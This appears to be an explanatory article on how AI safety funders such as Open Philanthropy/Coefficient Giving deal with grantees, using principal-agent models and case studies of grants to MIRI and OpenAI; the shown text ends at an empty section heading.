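# How funders and grantees deal with each other in effective altruism and AI safety philanthropy

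## Why a funder and a grantee can want different things

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Over the past decade, some of its largest donors have put a growing share of their giving into AI safety, meaning research, policy work and training that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. They give most of this money as grants. The donors cannot do the research themselves, and they often have trouble telling whether researchers are doing it well.

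### What a grant is, and whose hands it passes through

A grant is money that a funder gives a grantee, usually in advance, for work that benefits somebody else. Under a contract, the buyer describes the goods, inspects them on arrival and can refuse to pay. An investor takes a share of the profits and eventually learns from the accounts whether the investment was a good one. A funder who makes a grant has neither of these ways to judge the result.

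Some funders invest in companies as well as making grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest funder in the field, also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it announced that by default it gives its shares in those companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory maintained by the charitable grants platform Manifund. Coefficient also funds work on AI policy, and it does not want a financial stake in companies that the policy would affect.

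Several people usually stand between the donor and the person who does the work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a grant of $70 million or more over two years to Redwood Research, a technical research laboratory. Most of Coefficient's money comes from two donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient is the funder, the organisation that gives the money out. Two of its employees, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, were the grantmakers, who investigated the case and recommended the grant. Redwood is the grantee, and its individual researchers decide what to do each day. The chain can be longer when a grantee makes grants of its own. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and made more than 1,200 grants in the first ten months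 of 2026.

Aims can differ at every step between donor and researcher, even when everyone acts in good faith. The donor wants less risk from AI. The funder's staff want that too, but they may also want their organisation to grow, and the sum it gives away is the easiest sign of growth to point to. Coefficient Giving recognises this, and says in its post that the dollar totals are a proxy and that moving money is not the goal. A grantmaker also has a reputation to protect, and a public failure will hurt it more than a missed good grant, because nobody hears about grants that were never made. This matters more as grantmakers gain discretion. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The director of a grantee organisation has a payroll to meet, and a researcher there may care most about the paper that will lead to the next job.

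The donor's aims may not be the correct ones, and economists who study foreign aid have run into trouble by assuming they are. King (2026), in *Motivation and information in foreign aid*, observes that most models of aid equate the donor's aims with the public good, despite ample evidence that donor governments also pursue security and commercial interests. King's own model includes self-interested donors, who care about inputs such as the amount spent; paternalistic donors, who care about outcomes but judge them by their own preferences; and responsive donors, who go by the preferences of the people affected. Most AI safety donors look paternalistic by that standard, because the people affected are everyone alive and everyone yet to be born, and donors do not poll them. This hardly matters when the question is whether to avoid extinction, but it could matter a good deal when the question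 is how much useful technology to give up for a given reduction in risk.

### Who gives the money

Manifund lists thirteen funders, with the amount each gave to AI safety in 2025 and the amount it expects each to give in 2026. Many of the figures are uncertain, for the reasons in the last column.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025: public grant lists; 2026: staff statements |
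| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | 2026: a target in hiring material that Longview later removed |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | 2026: an upper limit across all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation (British and Swedish pooled fund) | no figure | $100M | 2026: a target in a job posting |
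| Survival and Flourishing Fund (money from Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz) | $35M | $64M | 2026: the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons (joint grant rounds for several donors) | $0 | $45M | The organisers' forecast for their first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (multi-donor fund for urgent gaps) | about $15M | $40M | 2025: an estimate; 2026: private communications with Manifund |
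| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation) | $10M | $20M | 2026: Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | close to $0 | $11M | 2026: projection from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (money from the German investor Jan Beckers) | no figure | about $10M | Manifund's estimate, from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2026: projection from ten months |
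| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | 2026: money left when the older fund closed |

The rows total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, and Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Both totals are too high by an unknown amount, because money that passes from one funder to another appears in both rows. Some of the thirteen rows also share a source of money. Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient, part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and part of Lightcone Commons.

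The sources disagree even on the largest row. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, while Manifund got $409 million by adding up the public grant lists of two whole funds. Those lists omit some large grants. AI is only part of Coefficient's giving. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its chief executive (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and was on track for $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

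Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to sell shares to the public, and Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the sales would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The new donors would include current and former staff of AI companies, who would have a stake of their own in what AI safety organisations do. Coefficient is recruiting such donors, while Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

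### Hidden action and hidden information

Such a chain is prone to what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to pursue your aims when they know more than you (the principal) and you cannot fully observe them. The problem comes in two forms, which call for different remedies.

Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises when a funder cannot see what a grantee does after the money arrives. Suppose a researcher receives a year's salary to study how a language model represents false statements. A few months in, the project looks hopeless, and the researcher gradually shifts to work that is easier to publish. The final report describes a year of work with mixed results, and the funder cannot tell from it whether the original question was hard or the researcher stopped working on it.

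Hidden information is anything an applicant knows about themselves or their project before the grant that the funder doesn't. For example, an applicant might show their plan to two experts, who both find a flaw in it, and leave this out of the application. If the funder then makes a grant it should have refused, monitoring the project afterwards won't correct that mistake. Hidden information also affects who applies. Strong researchers have offers from universities and AI companies, while researchers without offers have every reason to apply to every funder. Economists call it adverse selection when weak applicants are the most likely to apply.

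To cope, several of the largest funders mostly avoid open applications. Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not answer most of the proposals it gets. This keeps out weak applicants, but also good ones whom nobody at the funder has met. Others let anyone apply and then choose among the applications. When grantmaking.ai, a project hosted by Manifund, offered $1 million in 2026, it drew 581 applications and funded 33. BlueDot's Rapid Grants take about fifteen minutes to apply for and have averaged about $3,000, so a bad grant costs little.

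King notes that the literature on aid also covers hidden action by the principal, here the funder. A funder may skim the reports it demands, or hint at a renewal it has no firm plan to give, and the grantee can no more see this than the funder can see into the laboratory.

In AI safety, a grantee's reputation and a report written after the grant give funders little protection, and less when funders are in a hurry to give. *We Don’t Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates*, a post on an effective altruism forum, makes this point, but it goes too far in describing the field as a classic case in which researchers have "every incentive" to present their work as safety work to get money. People who wanted only money would do better at an AI company than on a grant.

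### Paying for results

The obvious remedy for hidden action is to reward results, and a standard model shows when this works. The version below is the single-task case of the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), with a funder as principal and a grantee as agent.

The funder cannot see the grantee's effort, e, but can see a result, x, which depends on effort and on noise:

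x = e + noise

The noise stands for everything else that moves the result, luck above all. It has an average of zero and a variance of σ². The funder pays a + bx, where a is a fixed sum and b is the reward for each unit of result. Effort costs the grantee ce²/2, so that each further hour is more of a burden than the one before. The grantee also dislikes risk, to a degree r. Taking all this together, the arrangement is worth the following to the grantee:

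a + be − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2

The last term is the cost of living with an income that swings with luck. The grantee chooses the effort that makes the whole expression as large as possible, which is e = b/c. Now suppose that each unit of effort is worth 1 to the funder. Payments between the two cancel out, so their joint gain is e − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2. Putting in e = b/c and looking for the b that makes this largest gives

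b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

When r and c are both 1, the best b is 1/1.25, or 0.8, if the variance is 0.25, and 1/10, or 0.1, if the variance is 9. Between these two cases, effort drops from 0.8 to 0.1 and the joint gain drops from 0.4 to 0.05. Without noise, the joint gain would be 0.5. If the funder ignored the noise and kept b at 0.8 when the variance was 9, the joint gain would be negative, because effort would add 0.48 after its cost and the risk would subtract 2.88.

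When results depend mostly on luck, a reward for results is mostly a reward for luck. The grantee wants compensation for bearing that risk, and the funder gets little in return for paying it. By the same formula, the reward for results should be weaker for people who can bear less risk. With a variance of 0.25, raising r from 1 to 4 lowers the best b from 0.8 to 0.5. An individual who lives on one grant can probably bear less risk than a large organisation with several funders.

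Grants seldom carry bonuses, so the usual reward is renewal. A grantee whose first year looks good gets a second grant, often a larger one, while a grantee whose first year looks bad may have to let people go. In the model, b is then how much renewal depends on visible results. Renewal is cruder than a bonus because it tends to be all or nothing, and the grantee's whole income depends on it. A grantee that needs one funder's renewal may also become careful about what it says in public. Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where steady effort adds up. Research grants don't fit that description well, so the numbers above indicate the direction of the effect but not what value b should have.

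### Rewarding the part that shows

So far the grantee has had one task, but real grantees have several. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main contribution is to show how much this changes. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher who earns more for higher scores will take time from the parts of the job that tests don't measure.

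Their formal result concerns a building contractor who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner cannot. Assume that giving more attention to one task always makes it harder to attend to the other, and that a job done with no care at all is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the contractor to put all their attention into that. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk at all. The result also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus because they do not dislike it, which seems a safe assumption for researchers.

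A funder can count papers, talks, meetings with officials and people who finish a course, but it can't easily count bad ideas dropped early or months spent checking results that turned out to be wrong. If papers without careful thought are worth nothing, the contractor's case applies and the funder should not reward papers at all. If the visible output is valuable by itself, like a clean dataset or a well-run conference, some reward makes sense. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer does best to group tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure, with strong rewards for the easily measured job and weak ones for the other. For a funder, this would mean buying the dataset under a contract and paying for the open-ended research with a grant. They also show that when good work is hard to measure, an employer can limit what else the worker does instead of offering rewards, as a funder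 does when it restricts a grant to one purpose.

Goodhart's law is related to the contractor's problem, but it concerns what the principal can still learn from a measure rather than where effort goes. It holds that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Before anyone attached a reward to them, the scores were some guide to what pupils knew, but her pupils' scores no longer were. Grantees rarely need to cheat to produce the same effect. They can split one paper into three, or count everyone who opened the course website as a participant. This can happen with any proxy measure, meaning something countable that a funder uses in place of the result that matters.

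### Grantees who care

The standard model assumes that the agent cares about pay and avoiding effort, which poorly describes most people who apply for AI safety grants. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models organisations such as charities, schools and hospitals, whose staff want the mission to succeed for its own sake.

In the model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the chance of success equals the agent's effort. That effort equals the bonus for success plus the value the agent personally places on success, so the principal can offer a smaller bonus to an agent who cares more. As long as the agent has no attractive offer elsewhere, the best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the principal and what it is worth to the agent, or zero if the agent cares at least as much as the principal. If success is worth 0.5 to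 a funder, a grantee who values it at 0.1 should get a bonus of 0.2 and will put in effort of 0.3. A grantee who values it at 0.4 should get a bonus of only 0.05 and will put in effort of 0.45, so the funder gets more effort for a smaller bonus by choosing the second grantee.

This is the best argument for the trusting style of much effective altruist grantmaking, but it has limits, some of which Besley and Ghatak point out themselves. When agents have good offers elsewhere, the principal has to match them, less a discount for the agents' motivation, and this brings incentive pay back. AI companies pay very well, and Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries. Matching people by mission can also make an organisation conservative and slow to change. And an outside donor who makes money conditional on a change of mission weakens the motivation of the people who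 do the work, since they care less about the new mission than they did about the old one.

For a grantmaker, the model's most serious limit is its assumption that everybody can see who cares about what. Grant applicants know which concerns a funder likes to read about, and sincere and insincere applications use the same words. A shared mission reduces the problem of hidden action (what grantees do unobserved), but it makes hidden information (whether they really share the mission) more important. Even a sincere applicant may disagree with the funder, since two people can both badly want to prevent an AI catastrophe and each think the other's research is useless.

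### Why AI safety is a hard case

In much of philanthropy, results are noisy and poorly measured. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can at least count them, and researchers can compare malaria in villages with and without nets. AI safety funders have much less evidence for judging their grants.

Grants can take decades to show results. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped to remove and secure nuclear weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union, as an encouraging example. The programme began in the early 1990s, and the presidential praise the paper cites dates from around 2012. A grantmaker deciding on a one-year renewal cannot wait twenty years for evidence that the work succeeded.

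Nunn-Lugar also shows a deeper difficulty. Officials could count the warheads, but they could not tell whether the programme had prevented a catastrophe, because a prevented catastrophe looks like one that was never going to happen. A funder would like to know a grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. For most AI safety grants, the funder can observe only what happened with the grant, and nobody has yet seen the bad outcome it is meant to prevent.

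Experts also disagree about what progress would look like. Jaan Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Schmidt Sciences funds safety research too, but its wider AI programme leans more towards speeding up AI capabilities, according to Manifund. One of these funders might count a project as a loss when the other counts it as a success. In the linear model, noise averages zero, so more effort produces a better result on average, but a funder and a grantee may not agree on which results are better.

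*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that every grant is "an expensive decision made with too little information". *What’s wrong with grantmaking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that applicants have to diagnose the field, design a project and propose themselves to run it, all in one document, and that the grantmaker must then judge all three together. A rejection may therefore reflect doubts about the diagnosis, the design or the person, and an applicant who is given no reason cannot tell which.

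Open Philanthropy responded to uncertainty with hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most of its grants will fail, since a few large successes may justify the whole portfolio. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million. Nine achieve nothing, and the tenth does as much good as $30 million of safe grants. The funder has done three times as much good as it would have with $10 million of safe grants, but nine grantees have spent a year on work that achieved nothing. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out whether real portfolios look like this, and offered $1,500 to have it carried out.

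The reasoning is sound for a donor who cares about the total amount of good, but following it makes hidden action much harder to detect. Suppose that four grantees in five are diligent and succeed one time in ten, while the fifth coasts and succeeds one time in fifty. The funder should be 80% confident that a given grantee is diligent before any results come in, and 79% confident after a failure. A success would raise that to 95%, but only about one grant in twelve succeeds. The funder therefore learns almost nothing about a grantee from a failed project, and has to judge diligence by knowing the person beforehand or by looking closely at what the grantee did with the year.

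## Open Philanthropy and MIRI: judging research the funder could not assess alone

A funder can examine a grantee's work closely only if someone it trusts understands it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had trouble finding such people when it considered funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mainly wrote and held conferences about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to mathematics. Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to MIRI, totaling about $14.6 million, although it doubted the value of the research from the start.

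### The 2016 review

In its main research programme, Agent Foundations, MIRI looked for gaps in the theory of good reasoning. One problem involved a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot fully verify a successor that uses the same logic. Another problem was how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has had time to work out. A digit of π far beyond any yet computed either is a 7 or isn't, so ordinary probability theory gives "it is a 7" a probability of zero or one. Someone who hasn't computed the digit should presumably say one in ten, and MIRI wanted a theory that would justify that answer.

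Few people had the background to judge MIRI's research, which did not always fit into an academic field. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months. It preferred work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them and because Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have collaborated on older papers. The sample was therefore a better guide to what another hire would produce than to MIRI's best work.

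Four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) split up four of the results, with two advisers reading each. Eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, reviewed the same four results. The fifth result, a method called logical induction, had no written paper yet, and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme as a whole.

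Nick Beckstead, the grantmaker who led the investigation, asked the two groups different questions, according to an email that MIRI's executive director published with his reply to the reviews (Soares, 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*). The outsiders judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning under computational limits. Only the advisers judged whether more results like these would reduce the risk from AI. This division was sensible because a professor can find errors in a proof without ever having thought about AI risk.

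Three of the papers were public, and their reviews appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The last column below gives Soares's probability, before the reviews, that an outside reviewer would call the paper good.

| Paper | Outside reviewers: how hard to reproduce? | Advisers: how promising for AI safety? | Soares's forecast of "good" |
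|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (programs that check proofs about their successors) | About 20 people could start at once; they would need well under a year | One said "fairly typical", the other "less promising than usual" | 10% |
| *Inductive Coherence* (probabilities that respect logical relations) | Neither gave an estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" | 20% |
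| *Asymptotic Convergence* (predicting computations whose answers arrive late) | One said a couple of weeks for an expert, longer to write up properly; the other said a day or two for a graduate student | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" | 8% |

The outside reviewer of the first paper called it an important milestone, though nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. The third paper got the worst reviews. One outside reviewer found gaps in its main proof and pointed to earlier work that already allowed unlimited delays. The other believed no earlier paper had considered unlimited delays, so even specialists disagreed about what was new.

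Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to very powerful AI within twenty years.

### MIRI's reply

Soares had written that serious technical flaws would surprise him. He later agreed with nearly all of the harsher outside review of the third paper and conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications of the disputed steps.

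His main defence was that the reviewers had separately judged two papers that mattered together. *Inductive Coherence* gives a method that respects logical relations, so two claims that cannot both be true never get probabilities that add up to more than one. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives a method that learns from patterns, such as how often each digit has turned up in π so far. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction.

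Before the reviews came in, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had said he expected any technique people could use in a safe AI to have a very simple core, which a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think obvious. If he was right, the time a graduate student would need to reproduce a result is a poor measure of its value.

This argument has some merit, because many good ideas look easy afterwards. But it could be used to defend bad easy results just as well as good ones. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that is right, their lukewarm reviews are little evidence against MIRI, but a funder still has no evidence in MIRI's favour.

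### When the experts disagree about the problem

Soares traced most of the dispute to two questions about AI that reading a proof more carefully doesn't answer. The first was how hard it is to make a very capable system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. The second was whether basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

Beckstead asked Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers only how much MIRI's research would help if the problem it addresses turned out to matter, so their reviews could not settle disagreements about how likely the problem was to matter. Suppose the value of the research is that likelihood multiplied by how much the research would help. To use invented numbers, say MIRI puts the likelihood at 50% and a sceptical adviser puts it at 2%, but they agree on how much the research would help. MIRI then values the work 25 times as highly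 as the adviser does. If the reviewers persuade both of them that the research would help only half as much as they had thought, both estimates halve and MIRI's is still 25 times as high.

Four advisers judged p, and the result depended on who they were. Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. An equally plausible explanation is that people who find a problem unimportant stop thinking about it. In reviewing the third paper, one adviser recommended other approaches to the same problem, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, and admitted that the list was very biased. Because the reviews are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether the adviser was recommending his own work.

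Expert review helped Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's competence. The reviewers found a weak proof and gave Open Philanthropy grounds to turn down a much larger grant. On the research's relevance, the review mostly showed that the disagreement was reasonable. One adviser doubted that the problem in the first paper was real, but also wrote that anyone who thought the matter was clear-cut had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument.

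AI has since advanced through deep learning, the case in which the advisers thought MIRI's work least likely to help. That counts in the advisers' favour but doesn't settle the dispute, because Soares also expected that people would probably lack a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems, and he thought this lack of understanding was what made them dangerous.

### Why a grant followed anyway

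Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided on $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as the largest grant it had received.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all. It was unsure of its own assessment, and if MIRI's research was better than it looked, few traditional funders would fund it. It hoped the money would bring more technical people into a very small field and keep an unusually pessimistic point of view represented there. The advisers and decision-makers also generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early writing on how to give an AI the right values, and part of the money compensated senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

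None of this pointed to a particular sum. Open Philanthropy thought any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year was defensible, and it chose the one it felt would best signal its attitude. Other donors would read the amount as a verdict, so Open Philanthropy had to consider what they would infer from the grant as well as what it would buy. To make its attitude clear, it also published its reasoning at length, after MIRI's staff had reviewed the text.

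Open Philanthropy also said that it would likely renew the grant after one year and that it expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two. To continue funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### One favourable reviewer

The increase came after one year. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also considered the researcher outstanding.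 Second, Open Philanthropy had made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, after hearing from its advisers. One review can nonetheless justify a larger grant, because under hits-based giving the funder cares about the small chance of a very large success. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 2% chance that the research is extremely valuable, and that an expert of this kind would be enthusiastic 50% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it were not. One enthusiastic review raises the chance to about 9%. The funder still thinks the research will probably achieve little, but the expected gain from a hit has more than quadrupled.

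The calculation changes if the funder has been looking for an enthusiast. If it asks five such experts and notes only whether any are excited, at least one will be 97% of the time for extremely valuable research and 41% of the time for the rest. The chance that the research is extremely valuable then rises to only about 5%. Open Philanthropy says that it had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was comparably excited about MIRI's work, but it does not say how many people it asked about logical induction. In its defence, the new reviewer was judging a result that the outside reviewers of 2016 never saw. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory based on one review, and that it was also relying on its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI.

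As another kind of check, Open Philanthropy made the expanded support in its 2017 grant conditional on MIRI's ability to raise about half of its budget elsewhere, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). Open Philanthropy aimed to pay the other half. This condition protects a grantee from depending too heavily on one funder, but it is weaker as a test of quality because the other donors may be following Open Philanthropy.

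### Research that outsiders could not read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would no longer publish new results by default (MIRI's *2018 Update*, 2018). The policy covered its research overall, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). A group like MIRI can have good reasons for secrecy, since a better theory of reasoning might also help someone build a more capable and dangerous AI. But the policy took away the material Open Philanthropy had based its reviews on, since a funder needs the grantee's permission to send unpublished results to outside professors.

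The funder can still ask for a private briefing, like the one on logical induction in 2016. But a grantee will normally brief only people it trusts, who are more likely to share its view of the problem. A funder can also count things such as hires. *2018 in review* reported three new research staff and forecast six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But hiring shows only that a grantee is spending the money, and a funder that looks mainly at hires may encourage a grantee to grow too fast.

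A grantee that doesn't publish has no reason to split its work into extra papers, which was one advantage of secrecy. But secrecy also makes it harder for a funder to check what the grantee is doing.

The earlier reviews were also becoming outdated. MIRI described 2017 as a big transitional year, in which it took on projects that relied much more on programming. The 2016 reviewers had examined MIRI's mathematics and said almost nothing about its newer machine learning research because so little of it existed.

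Individual donors continued to give. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors in the fundraiser that began days after the announcement, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million (MIRI 2018). One fundraiser isn't enough to tell whether the policy put donors off.

### A committee to set the amount

By 2019 Open Philanthropy was using a committee to decide how much to give MIRI and several other large grantees in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that staff and trusted outside advisers read material from the grantees, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget. They could also vote to save some of it for later. Each grant was the average of the votes.

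The committee was meant to fix two problems. Open Philanthropy found it hard to decide how large each grant should be, and it felt it provided too little oversight for the share of these organisations' budgets that it paid. It also warned that other donors seemed to overestimate the depth of its investigations.

Averaging lets a minority view count. If five members vote to give a grantee $0, $0, $1 million, $2 million and $7 million, the average is $2 million. Paying only what a majority would support would give $1 million, and requiring everyone's agreement would give nothing. Open Philanthropy chose averaging partly to leave room for individual judgement. However, members can gain by exaggerating. If the member who voted for $7 million wants the final grant to be $4 million, they can vote for $17 million instead, provided that the budget is large enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund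 has since used an algorithm to combine its assessors' views.

Averaging also works best when people make different mistakes. Averaging five members' votes reduces the variance of the error by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 16% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they have all read the same material from the grantee. More votes therefore could not make up for most outsiders' inability to check the research.

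The committee set the amounts of two grants to MIRI. The February 2019 grant totaled $2,652,500 over two years, including a later addition (Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). The 2020 grant was $7,703,750 over two years. On both grants' pages, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before. Neither page describes a new assessment of the research like the one Open Philanthropy had expected to make two years after its first grant to MIRI.

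According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant together covered about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. This exceeded Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had become a partner in Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Without his contribution, the share would have been about 50%.

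Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two of its own teams.

### What became of the research

Soares and Yudkowsky have since come to regard their past alignment research as a failure. In 2024 MIRI moved its focus from technical research to policy and public outreach, a change it explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. As of March 2026, the recent entries in MIRI's list of publications included papers on the limits of AI evaluations and on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI work.

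The sceptical reviewers of 2016 may have been right, but the research's failure doesn't prove it. They had judged the Agent Foundations papers, while much of the later money paid for different work that they never saw. The failure doesn't prove that the grants were mistakes either, because Open Philanthropy knew that the research would probably fail and was paying for the chance that it wouldn't. To learn more from the outcome, a funder would need to know whether the ideas were wrong or MIRI had pursued them badly, and outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the unpublished results.

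## OpenAI and Epoch AI: what a funder can do when a grantee changes course

In March 2017, between its first two grants to MIRI, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and much better funded than MIRI. Open Philanthropy also got a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. As a director, he could see OpenAI's budget, plans and unpublished research. OpenAI later became a very large business, and by 2026 its nonprofit parent was making its own safety grants.

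Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI trends, never changed course as sharply as OpenAI. But AI safety donors had paid for much of its work, and some of their allies felt cheated when they learned that OpenAI had paid for Epoch's best-known benchmark. They were angrier in April 2025, when three of Epoch's staff left to found a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a seat

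OpenAI's mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely, although in 2017 it spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought that supporting such a laboratory would probably do some good in itself, but its main reason for the grant was the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy was looking for a laboratory that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed some of the best researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. Such a laboratory could give safety researchers good jobs and make their concerns respectable, and it would have a say in policy if powerful AI seemed close. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn about the field and get to know its leading researchers.

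At $10 million a year, the grant was twenty times the size of MIRI's. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not fully explain the amount, but argued that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years. In that case, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also argued that a close relationship with OpenAI would be useful in more possible futures than any one line of research, since nobody can plan well for events more than ten years away. It predicted OpenAI's importance well.

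Open Philanthropy also believed that OpenAI's leaders shared its values. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which it thought might increase the risk. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreements, though it expected some might appear later.

The two organisations were close in other ways. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had helped Open Philanthropy review MIRI's papers, worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. It also said that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom were on OpenAI's payroll. It had talked to other laboratories and safety organisations too, but a reader cannot tell how much of the favourable opinion came from people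 with no stake in OpenAI.

### What a director can do that a report cannot

Most funders settle for reports, which arrive after the grantee has made its decisions. A director hears about decisions beforehand, can ask for documents, and votes on the budget and on who runs the organisation. A funder with a board seat therefore has a better chance than most of spotting hidden action. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue there for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work.

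But under American law, the directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to the organisation and its mission, even if a funder suggested them for the board. Karnofsky could press Open Philanthropy's concerns only as far as he believed they served OpenAI. He also had only one vote, so he needed to persuade other directors before he could change anything they opposed.

A director must also keep secrets, which makes this kind of influence hard to evaluate. An Open Philanthropy employee has reportedly said that the board seat led to improvements at OpenAI, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Her account may well be true, but other donors have to take somebody's word for what happened in private, which is the position Open Philanthropy was trying to escape.

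### How the influence shrank

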